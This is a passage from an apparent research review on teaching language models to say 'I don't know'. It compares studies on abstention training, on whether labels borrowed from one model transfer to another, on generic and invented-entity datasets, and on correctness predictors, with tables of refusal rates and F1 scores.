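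None of the eight pairs exactly matches the situation of a developer with an old dataset, whose labels came from last year's version of the model now in training. In the same paper, researchers trained Gemma-3 models on the models' own traces, so they had what they needed to test transfer from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3, but the transfer table doesn't include that pair.

### Why the combined score hides the failure

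Altinisik and colleagues combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F1 score, the harmonic mean 2PR / (P + R). They define recall as C / (C + R⁻), where C is the number of correct answers and R⁻ is the number of questions that the model answered correctly before training but refuses afterward.

A model that never abstains has R⁻ = 0, so its recall is 100%. If it answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, its precision is a and its F1 is 2a / (1 + a). For a = 0.78, roughly Gemma-2-9B's precision before training, F1 is about 0.88. A strong model can therefore get a high F1 without learning anything about abstention. The paper's tables don't show this baseline because they leave recall and F1 blank for the untrained models. The third column below gives the baseline F1, calculated from each model's original precision and a recall of 100%.

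| Traces from | Trained model | F1 before training, if recall is 100% | F1, borrowed traces | F1, own traces | Recall, borrowed traces | Recall, own traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 95.0 | 85.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 74.1 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 89.7 |
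| Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | 74.1 | 76.7 | 82.0 | 98.8 | 89.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | 87.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 99.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 81.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 88.9 |

The two rows for Gemma-2-9B show most clearly that choosing a dataset by F1 can favor one that fails to teach abstention. When trained on traces from Qwen2.5-7B, the model had an F1 of 88.7, abstained on 1.5% of questions and answered about 20% wrongly. When trained on traces from Gemma-2-2B, it had a slightly lower F1 of 88.5, but it abstained on 16.8% and answered only about 12% wrongly.

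The truthful rate in the earlier experiment has the opposite bias, so neither number alone is safe for judging whether a dataset can be reused for another model. Reporting the four outcomes separately avoids this problem, and both papers do so for models trained on their own data.

### Is the model family the explanation?

Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-family transfers failed. They suggest that each family has its own internal representation of uncertainty, so signals from one family don't match the representations of another. They advise developers to make traces with a model from the same family or a higher-capacity model.

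The table partly supports the first half of this. Each of the four sets of traces had its largest effect on the model that wrote it, a smaller effect on the other model in the family, and almost none outside the family. For example, after training on traces from Qwen2.5-7B, that model abstained on 29.3% of questions, Qwen2.5-3B on 15.4% and Gemma-2-9B on 1.5%. Part of the difference arises because models that know more have less reason to abstain, but Gemma-2-9B abstained on 16% after training on its own traces, so its knowledge can't account for the 1.5%.

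Gemma-2-2B abstained on 4.3% of questions after training on traces from Gemma-2-9B, a model from the same family, and on 4.1% after training on traces from the unrelated Qwen2.5-3B. If shared representations were enough for transfer, the Gemma-2-9B traces should have transferred successfully.

The mechanism also has a gap. The labelling model's internal signals can reach the trained model only through the text of the trace, and that text explicitly gives the reason for abstaining, which is that the first and last answers name different people. Any model that writes its own two answers could compare them in the same way, however it represents uncertainty internally. Every dataset in the study also already contained text from another model, because Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the verification questions and the consistency judgments. The Qwen models learned to abstain when trained on such mixtures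 if the answers were their own, and the transfer experiment changed the source of those answers.

A cross-family model could fail at several points. It might skip the written check and answer directly, as it did before training. It might write the check but give the same answer both times, perhaps because training on another model's correct answers has encouraged it to repeat a guess confidently. Or it might detect that its answers disagree and give one anyway, which would best fit the researchers' explanation. The paper doesn't report how often each of these happened, and I-don't-know rates alone can't show it, but reading a few hundred outputs probably would. A skipped check seems the most likely explanation for Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores didn't change at all.

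Formatting failures of this kind occur when one model learns from others. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) describes a method that combines a weak and a strong teacher into one source of guidance for a student model. The combination raised the probability of an opening token that broke the required response format from 1.25% under the strong teacher to 71.10%. The trained student then began its reasoning with that token, for reasons unrelated to what it knew.

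The same paper found that students can learn abstention from other models under different conditions. It used SQuAD2.0, in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. With the paper's own method, a Qwen3 student abstained correctly on 71.59% of the relevant questions and a Llama student on 73.04%, both more often than the strong teacher. On SQuAD2.0, however, whether a question has an answer depends only on the passage, so a correct label is correct for every model. The results therefore show that a student can learn abstention from another model when the teacher's labels are valid for the student, but they don't show what happens when the labels aren't valid.

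These results count against the advice about higher capacity. Within each family, training the less capable model on the more capable model's traces worked less well than the reverse. The cross-family pairs provide little evidence about capacity because they matched models of similar size, but Gemma-2-9B answered considerably more questions correctly before training than Qwen2.5-7B (77.0% against 67.1%), and its traces produced the lowest abstention rate in the table. The results suggest that a developer who had to borrow traces would do better to take them from a smaller model in the same family, but this rests on two pairs, each apparently trained once.

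### Why the two experiments disagree

Training on another model's labels made Llama-2-7b-chat refuse too often and made most of the Qwen and Gemma models refuse too rarely. The papers differ in several ways that could explain these opposite results.

One difference is the share of refusals in the training data. Under Llama's own labels, 55% of the TriviaQA test questions were unknown, and Mistral's and Baichuan's training sets contained even more refusals. The traces probably contained far fewer. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, gets only about 22% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and the filter discards cases where it repeats its error. A smaller share of refusals should lead to less abstention, but it can't explain the cross-family failures, because traces from the same labelling model did produce abstention in other models. Traces from Qwen2.5-3B led Qwen2.5-7B to abstain on a quarter of the questions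 but had little effect on Gemma-2-2B.

The relative strength of the labelling and trained models explains more of the earlier experiment's results than of the later one's. Mistral and Baichuan counted as weaker than Llama at the chosen threshold, and their labels caused over-refusal, as the imitation argument predicts. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, a stronger labelling model led to too little abstention, which also fits the argument. Between families, it made no difference whether the labelling model was stronger or weaker. Training Gemma-2-9B on traces from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B should have caused over-refusal, but Gemma-2-9B almost never abstained.

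The target text seems a better explanation. In the first experiment, the target for every question labelled unknown was the same one-sentence refusal. A model can learn to produce that sentence without learning anything else, so too many examples easily push it towards refusing everything. In the second, the refusal comes at the end of a long passage containing another model's answers, and the trained model reaches it only if its own answers disagree. When the labelling model was right, the passage also trains the other model to state a fact twice and call its answers consistent, whether or not it had already learned the fact. Such training could well encourage a model to answer.

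The strength of the training may matter too. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for up to ten passes through the data. Altinisik and colleagues used 0.0000005, two hundred times lower, for two passes. Training this light could leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged when the text is unlike anything it would write itself. It was strong enough to teach a model to abstain when the data was its own, since knowledge probing made Qwen2.5-3B refuse 61% of the questions under the same settings. But that data combined short refusals with the model's own labels, so the result doesn't show what light training does with another model's labels.

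The most informative missing experiment is therefore knowledge probing with another model's labels, using the same Qwen and Gemma pairs and training settings. If Gemma-2-9B learned to refuse from Qwen2.5-7B's short labels, the traces would be the cause of the failure in the second experiment, and a team could reuse labels across families as long as it didn't reuse the other model's text. If Gemma-2-9B still refused almost nothing, family differences would be a much more credible explanation.

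To show whether the labels themselves matter, that experiment would also need the same share of refusals in each training set and a run with shuffled labels. If every known question were paired with the dataset's reference answer and every unknown question with the same fixed refusal, the wording would stay the same whichever model supplied the labels.

Much of the material for the Llama version is already public. OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know* (2024), the code and data release for the first experiment, includes the datasets for Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral and Baichuan, so a researcher could equalise the refusal shares without sampling new answers for training. It also includes a dataset for Llama-2-70b-chat, whose labels contain fewer refusals than the 7B model's. Training the 7B model on the 70B model's labels would test whether a stronger model's labels make a weaker one abstain too rarely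 when the targets are short refusals, which neither paper covers. The researcher would also have to retrain the own-label baseline, because the release's example command uses a learning rate of 0.00002 and the paper gives 0.0001.

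## Experiments with generic collections of unanswerable questions

Generic labels stay the same across models, so a team could build one collection and train every later checkpoint on it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the labels in existing benchmarks are fixed in this way. A model that learns to refuse unanswerable questions might also start refusing ordinary questions it would get wrong, or it might keep guessing at them.

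### Training a small model to refuse

*Abstain-R1* first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 4,600 examples from parts of AbstentionBench, for which the much larger DeepSeek-V3 wrote the responses. It then trained the Qwen model with reinforcement learning on SUM, a set of maths problems with unanswerable variants. One problem of this kind requires the value of x² + y but doesn't define y.

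About 30% of the questions in the second stage were unanswerable. On answerable questions, the model earned one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and lost a point for saying "I don't know". On unanswerable questions, it earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identified what was missing.

The table shows results on about 2,900 test questions, in percent. The last column is whatever remains after correct answers and refusals.

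| Version of the model | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, correct | Answerable, refused | Answerable, wrong or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 48.8 | 18.8 | 32.4 |
| Before training, five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| After both stages | 68.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 67.5 | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Trained without the penalty for refusing answerable questions | 82.4 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 17.7 |

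Generic training clearly works on generic questions, but a prompt with five examples, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the same gain. The test questions also come from the same sources as the training questions, which favours the trained model.

The table gives some indication of whether a model trained to refuse unanswerable questions also refuses answerable ones that it can't answer. The full version refused about 20 more of every 100 answerable questions than the version trained without unanswerable questions. It gave 10.3 fewer correct answers and 9.6 fewer wrong ones. The same number of random refusals would have removed about 13.5 correct answers and 6.4 wrong ones. So the model was more likely to refuse questions it would have got wrong, but roughly half of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer. This comparison is rough, because the two versions may also differ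 in ability, and many of the test questions involve maths or a supplied passage rather than recall of a fact.

Gains on other tests were smaller. Refusals on SelfAware rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the untrained 3B model already refused more of these questions than Qwen2.5-32B did (62.7%), so there was little left to learn on this test. The researchers also used Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test from *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). Half of its questions are unanswerable because a plausible wrong option replaces the right one. A model should refuse these whether or not it knows the right answer. Training raised refusals on them only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

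*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), which introduced SUM, makes a stronger claim for it. The paper found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. When SUM made up just 10% of the training data, the models regained much of the lost refusal behaviour, and the improvement extended to factual question answering. However, at least part of the paper's factual evidence probably concerns questions nobody can answer, since *Abstain-R1* follows it in reporting only the refusal rate on SelfAware.

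### The same data in different model families

One generic set can teach models from different families to refuse. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on the same mixture of TriviaQA questions and maths problems, with a quarter of the maths problems unanswerable. MiMo's refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions rose from 71.1% to 92.6%, and Qwen's from 53.9% to 93.4%. Both models also gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of difficult but answerable factual questions, where MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 12.4% and Qwen's from 70.6% to 5.0%.

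The reward may explain that second result more simply than the unanswerable questions do. On every short question, including those from TriviaQA, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, guessing earns p points on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below 0.1. Each model was therefore learning from its own successes and failures on TriviaQA, much as it would from a per-model dataset, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the generic questions contributed.

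Luo, He and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test across model families in *You Only Pass Once*. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Mistral model to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. These labels depend only on the text, so they are valid for every model. They trained each model on each of four datasets in turn, using LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights.

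Training lost nearly all its benefit when the test questions came from a different dataset, while changing the model family did little harm. Qwen2.5-7B judged 91.2% of questions correctly on average when they came from the dataset it had trained on. On the other three datasets it averaged 68.9%, slightly worse than the 71.3% it achieved without training. The other three models showed much the same pattern. Across all four models, LoRA training scored between 2.3 points below and 2.7 points above plain prompting on questions from a different dataset.

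Luo and colleagues found that a simpler method transferred better than LoRA. They subtracted the model's average internal state on unanswerable examples from its average on answerable ones, and used the resulting direction to score new questions. Accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 80.2% on unfamiliar datasets. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the researchers set its cutoff at the median score on each new dataset and made no such adjustment for LoRA. The median works as a cutoff only because exactly half the questions were unanswerable. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that recalibrating the cutoff fixed many apparent failures to transfer. Some of LoRA's drop in accuracy may therefore come from a badly placed cutoff rather than a failure to recognise unanswerable questions.

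### Per-model training tested on generic questions

Transfer looks stronger in the opposite direction, from a model's own labels to generic unanswerable questions. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on its own TriviaQA labels, then tested it on 8,857 questions from ALCUNA, a benchmark about entities invented by altering the attributes of real ones. The original model refused 91.67% of these questions when the prompt permitted refusal. The fine-tuned model refused 98.01%, although its training data contained no invented entities.

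A model that refused everything would have scored 100% on this test, and the fine-tuned model did refuse too much on TriviaQA. But another version was trained to prefer its own correct answers over refusals on known questions, and refusals over answers on unknown ones. It refused 98.08% of the ALCUNA questions and still answered 39.30% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, slightly more than the prompted model's 37.36%. The gain on invented entities therefore doesn't seem to require losing correct answers elsewhere.

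An and colleagues found that the effect of R-Tuning depends on the model. They applied it to Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on three sets of unanswerable questions.

| Test | Llama3-8B, prompted | Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, prompted | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCUNA (invented entities) | 78.4 | 98.3 | 85.9 | 78.2 |
| FalseQA (false premises) | 49.8 | 91.8 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
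| SelfAware | 50.9 | 98.1 | 74.4 | 82.6 |

Llama's scores are so high that it may be refusing too often, and checking this would require knowing how many answerable questions it refused after the same training. Qwen's gains were much smaller, and it got worse on invented entities. Per-model labels can evidently teach a model to refuse generic unanswerable questions, but a team that cares about false premises or invented names shouldn't count on them to do so.

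### Matching the answers as well as the refusals

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) reports both sides of this trade-off. Its method, Recall Rewrite, edits ordinary training conversations to remove claims that the model being trained doesn't know. A larger model splits each response into claims and writes five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The larger model then deletes the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

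The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 conversations, with and without this rewriting, and tested both versions on UnknownBench. Its three parts cover false premises (FalseQA), invented concepts (NEC) and ordinary questions with a noun replaced by an invented one (RefuNQ). Half the questions in each part were answerable. The paper reports precision and recall, which can be used to calculate how often each version refused an answerable question.

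| Test | Unanswerable refused, standard | Unanswerable refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, standard | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite | F1, standard | F1, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6 | 64.1 | 12 | 23 | 67.4 | 68.7 |
| NEC | 43.9 | 66.3 | 12 | 27 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| RefuNQ | 50.7 | 79.1 | 24 | 47 | 58.0 | 69.9 |

Recall Rewrite had the best F1 on all three tests, but its scores were only two or three points higher than a model would get by refusing every question. When half the questions are unanswerable, constant refusal gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 66.7. Recall Rewrite's accuracy is more reassuring, at 66% to 71% compared with 50% for constant refusal, although on FalseQA it was slightly lower than the standard version's.

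Some of the refusals on answerable questions may be correct. UnknownBench calls a question "answerable" if an answer exists, and a model with 4 billion parameters won't know every answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) raises the same problem with AbstentionBench, which has no separate category for answerable questions that the model can't answer. AbstentionBench therefore penalises a model for correctly declining a very hard maths problem. Generic tests like these can undervalue per-model training, since they penalise some of the refusals it is meant to produce.

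Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to generic training sets, in which they kept the numbers of refusals and ordinary responses fixed at 302 and 1,777 but varied how many of the factual claims in the ordinary responses were known to the model. They asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 214 times when all the claims in training had been known, 13 times when half had been known, and 4 times when none had been known.

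This experiment kept the share of refusals constant, unlike the one with Mistral's and Baichuan's labels, where that share changed along with the labelling model. How well the answers matched the model's knowledge still made a very large difference. The researchers couldn't keep everything else equal, because responses made only of unknown claims were somewhat shorter. They also tested only one model this way, and the half-known and fully unknown versions are more extreme than most real datasets.

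The result suggests that a generic collection depends on the model more than it appears to. Its answerable half includes questions that the model being trained would get wrong, and training on their reference answers could undo much of what the model learns from the refusals about unfamiliar facts. A team could avoid this by pairing the unanswerable questions with questions whose answers are in a supplied passage, or with questions about facts so common that any model of that size will know them. Nobody appears to have tested either approach.

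### Which kinds of question need training

AbstentionBench shows that how well models refuse unanswerable questions varies greatly with the type of question. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorted the datasets into six types: questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Models refused nearly all of one set of questions with no known answer, but almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a set of medical questions that lack key details of the case.

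Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters refused unanswerable questions at nearly the same average rate. Training models to reason at length made them worse at refusing, by 24% on average, and they often invented the missing information. A Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

The models in that study are now old, but newer results look similar. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 instructions for a robot and found similar refusal rates for the three sizes of GPT-5.4, though more reasoning effort lowered those rates. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models handled unanswerable questions worse, relative to answerable ones, than ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same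 models did.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the correct option either present or replaced by a wrong one. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention rates thus depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

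If models don't get better at noticing missing information as they get larger, a team can probably still use an old generic collection to train a new checkpoint. But the team should first test the checkpoint on each type of question. Training on a thousand questions about unsolved mysteries will do little good if the model already declines to answer nearly all of them but still makes up a dose when a question doesn't describe the patient.

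### Invented facts as a middle route

With invented facts, researchers can label questions by what a model knows without first sampling its answers. Liu and colleagues' training method, Prereq-Tune, uses different facts about the same invented person. For biographies, they asked GPT-4 to write about people who don't exist and discarded any biography whose subject's name matched a Wikipedia entry. They then broke each biography into statements and paraphrased each statement several times.

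Let θ₀ be the original model's weights. The researchers first train a knowledge add-on, Δ_know, on the paraphrased statements, so that θ₀ + Δ_know contains the invented facts. They then freeze Δ_know and train a skill add-on, Δ_skill, on the actual task, using the combined weights θ₀ + Δ_know + Δ_skill. After training, they remove Δ_know and use θ₀ + Δ_skill.

The abstention examples use the facts left out of the knowledge add-on, with "I don't know" as the target. These facts didn't exist when the models were originally trained, so they are guaranteed to be unknown.

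Accuracy depended heavily on the first step. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B directly on the same invented biographies, its biographies of real people were 15.4% accurate, compared with 32.7% after fine-tuning on real biographies. With the knowledge add-on in place during training, accuracy rose to 45.3%.

They also compared this method with an R-Tuning-style baseline trained on real questions. On real test questions that the model didn't know the answer to, the baseline said "I don't know" 85.32% of the time and Prereq-Tune 85.63%. On questions that it did know the answer to, the baseline mistakenly refused 35.51% of the time and Prereq-Tune 33.64%. The differences are small and the paper gives no error margins for them, so the two methods are best treated as tied.

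This is the closest available comparison of model-independent labels with a model's own labels, but the two methods differ in training procedure as well as in data. A clean test would fine-tune the same model twice with the same wording and share of refusals, once on generic questions and once on its own labels, and then check both versions on real facts the model doesn't know. Nobody seems to have published one. Still, a tie with per-model labels is a better result than any of the ordinary generic sets achieved. The invented text can be reused for every model, though the team has to train a new knowledge add-on each time.

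### Do models just learn to spot strange names?

A problem with invented entities is that their names may look invented. *HalluLens* (2025) creates test questions by recombining parts of existing names, which yields animals such as "Penapis lusitanica". This takes little work, and a program can check each new name against a reference list. But a model trained to refuse such questions might learn only to refuse when a name looks odd, which would not help with questions about obscure people who have ordinary names, such as John Smith.

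Models can detect invented names without being taught. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked a model whether various entities were real or fictional. On average, the model gave "real" a probability of 0.946 for real entities and 0.008 for invented ones. Training could easily build on this ability by teaching the model to refuse questions about names it already judges to be invented. But the ability concerns whether something exists, and a model may be quite sure that a river exists without knowing how long it is.

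Cheng and colleagues' results fit this worry. Their prompted model refused nearly all the questions about invented entities but only about half of the real ones labelled unknown. Their strict threshold explains part of the gap, but invented entities still seem to be the easier case.

Prereq-Tune is well defended against the objection because the same invented name appears with an answer in some training examples and with a refusal in others. To check that the model uses the add-on, Liu and colleagues trained two new add-ons with conflicting facts about the same invented people. The model's answers matched the add-on in use about 95% of the time.

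They also tested whether the skill carries over to real people and things. Using only invented facts, they trained a model to answer plainly, to say "I think it might be", or to say that it didn't know, depending on how often it had seen the fact. When asked about real entities, the model was generally more confident about those whose Wikipedia pages had more views. A rule about strange-looking names couldn't have produced that pattern, but a model could also learn to answer confidently about famous names, and page views are a crude measure of what a model knows.

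If the invented facts stay in the model, it may start to treat invented things as real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also tested a model after training it on confident documents about invented entities. The gap between the two averages shrank from 0.938 to 0.620, almost entirely because the model began to accept invented entities as real. Prereq-Tune should largely avoid this because it discards the knowledge add-on. Without the add-on, the model could answer only 4% of questions about the invented training facts, about the same as a model that had never seen them.

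Another way to avoid the objection is to use real names that a model has never encountered. *It's All Training* (2026) trained a model entirely on a searchable synthetic corpus of about 78 million entries, then asked it about 600 real entities outside the set used to generate the corpus. The model abstained on 401 of them, while OLMoE, a model trained on web text, abstained on 43. The names of 302 of the entities appeared nowhere in the training text, and the published figures imply that the synthetically trained model abstained on about 75% of these.

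All the names were real, so their oddness can't explain the refusals. The experiment suggests a way to get certain labels for real names, though it doesn't test whether training on invented names transfers. This labeling method requires access to the full training text, which outside teams rarely have, and an exact search will miss an entity that appears under another spelling.

### When generic labels expire

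Some generic labels are correct for every model only temporarily. A question about who will win the next election has no answer until the votes are counted. After that, a dataset that still labels it "I don't know" teaches over-refusal to any model trained on later text. This affects much of the older collections, because future events are one of the main categories in Known-Unknown Questions. Labels for unsolved problems can also become outdated, though less predictably. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* allows for this by describing such a question as one whose answer is "not known to anyone at present".

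A question about changing facts can need different labels for models with different knowledge cutoffs. AbstentionBench includes FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, and Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among the models they tested. A model trained on more recent text may be able to answer the same question. They also found that models with better accuracy on FreshQA tended to abstain less often on questions where they should have abstained.

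These labels depend on the model only through the cutoff date of its training data. A team could store a date with each question and update the labels by comparing that date with the new model's cutoff, without sampling any answers. For unsolved problems, a person has to check whether anyone has solved them. Questions with missing information, such as the weight of an unspecified watermelon, hardly ever need new labels, because later discoveries won't supply the missing details.

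## Studies of whether one model's errors predict another's

Several research groups have measured how well one model's right and wrong answers predict another's. None of them trained the second model to abstain, so even strong results don't show whether a model fine-tuned on labels made for another model would decline the questions it can't answer. However, these studies cover many more models than the two training experiments.

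Most of these studies use a correctness predictor, a model trained to estimate whether a given model's answer is right. A study can involve up to three models. One answers the questions, one predicts whether those answers are right, and one supplies the graded answers used to train the predictor.

| Case | Answers the questions | Predicts correctness | Supplies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a model's own labels | B | B | B |
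| Training on borrowed labels | B | B | A |
| Most cross-model tests | B | A | B |
| Pooled predictor | B | C | Several models, sometimes including B |

A team that reuses an old dataset trains its model on a record of a different model's errors. Most published tests instead keep the same record and change which model predicts the errors, so their results don't apply directly to reuse.

### An early test with two models

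The approach goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each TriviaQA question, then fine-tuned the whole model to predict from the question alone what fraction of its answers were correct. Their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions (0.5 is chance).

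A predictor could do well just by learning which questions are hard for every model. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. A alone answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and B alone answered another 826 correctly.

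| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher estimates for the questions it could answer, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. The estimates therefore contain some information specific to the model, but the gaps would have been much larger if each model had accurately predicted which questions it could answer.

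In a second test, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict both A's record and B's. The two models predicted A's record equally well, each with an AUC of 0.863. B predicted its own record better than A did, with an AUC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. They called these results mixed but encouraging.

The researchers could also have used these trained predictors to test borrowed labels, just by taking the version of B trained on A's record and scoring it on B's own answers. The tables for this experiment don't include that score.

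### Predictors that see the answer

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about self-knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded examples, this time giving the predictor both the question and the proposed answer. Mistral 7B judged Llama-2 7B's answers better than Llama-2 7B did. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which convert text to numbers without using the answering model, worked about as well as a simple classifier that used the answering model's frozen internal states.

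Kapoor and colleagues concluded from this that uncertainty estimates are probably not model-specific. They suggested using one strong model to estimate the reliability of many others, but this would still require a small set of graded answers from each.

A predictor that sees an answer can check it against its own knowledge, so Mistral may have done better because it knew more facts. To test how much the answers contributed, the researchers replaced them with wrong ones in the training data but kept the original labels. The predictor could then learn only which questions tended to be answered incorrectly. It still matched the classifier on frozen states, but it did much worse than a predictor trained with the real answers. Question patterns therefore explain part of the performance with real answers, and checking the answers explains much of the rest. A model that has to decide whether to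 refuse before it writes anything can't make that check.

### Generalized Correctness Models

*Generalized Correctness Models*, by Xiao, Patil and colleagues, tests correctness predictors with and without access to the answer. The researchers asked models to write free-form answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and had another model grade those answers against the answer key. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own correctness and each other's, and tested them on about 3,500 questions.

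| Answers | Predicts | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer shown | AUC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When Qwen and Llama were shown Llama's answers, Qwen was far better than Llama at judging whether they were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When the answers were hidden, the two models predicted Llama's correctness about equally well, at 77.6% and 78.2%.

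Those two accuracies are less informative than they look. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen answers 83.5%, so always predicting "right" would match those rates without learning anything. The AUCs are more useful because a constant guess would get 0.5. They support the researchers' conclusion for Llama, but Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Qwen's answers were right (0.763 to 0.732).

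The researchers then trained a single Qwen3-8B predictor on the records of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They tested it on two models outside that group and compared it with predictors trained on those two models' own records. All the predictors had access to the answers.

| Answers | Record used for training | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-mini's own | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.026 |
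| Phi-3-mini | Eight other models' | 0.800 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B's own | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-32B | Eight other models' | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a predictor's stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. An error of 0.017 means the probabilities are off by 1.7 percentage points on average.

For Phi-3-mini, other models' records were therefore slightly more useful than its own. This is the paper's best evidence that records carry over between models, but the test was easier than reusing abstention labels because the pooled predictor could grade each answer using its own knowledge and had about eight times as many training examples as the predictor trained on a single record. Longer training doesn't seem to explain the gain. A predictor trained on Llama3.1-8B's record until it stopped improving had an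 AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.912 for a pooled predictor trained the same way, though the pooled predictor still had a wider range of answers to learn from.

Pooling also helped when the predictor saw only the question. The AUC for predicting Llama3.1-8B rose from 0.735 with its own record alone to 0.781 with the records of all eight models, including its own. The paper doesn't report a test that both hides the answer from the predictor and leaves the answering model out of the pool, which would be the closest to reusing old abstention labels.

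Most of what the pooled predictor learned seems to apply to models in general. Its training prompts normally included the answering model's name. Removing the name from a version that otherwise received only the question and the chosen option barely changed the AUC (0.852 to 0.847). Accuracy fell more, from 0.789 to 0.763, perhaps because the name helps the predictor estimate how often that model is right overall.

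Changing the dataset caused more problems than changing the model. A pooled predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with AUCs of 0.896 and 0.895. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting its probabilities with a graded sample of 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031 and brought its accuracy to 0.844, the same as the other predictor's.

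### Changing the predictor or changing the record

Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating correctness is a skill that carries over between models. In their experiments, it hardly matters which model makes the prediction, but it matters a good deal which record of right and wrong answers that model is trained on. This does not support reusing labels, because a team that trains a new model on an old model's labels is replacing the new model's record with the old model's.

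The results support pooling records from several models, but they don't show that one model's record can replace another's. To test that, the researchers could have trained a predictor on Llama's record alone, scored it on Qwen's answers, and compared it with a predictor trained on Qwen's record.

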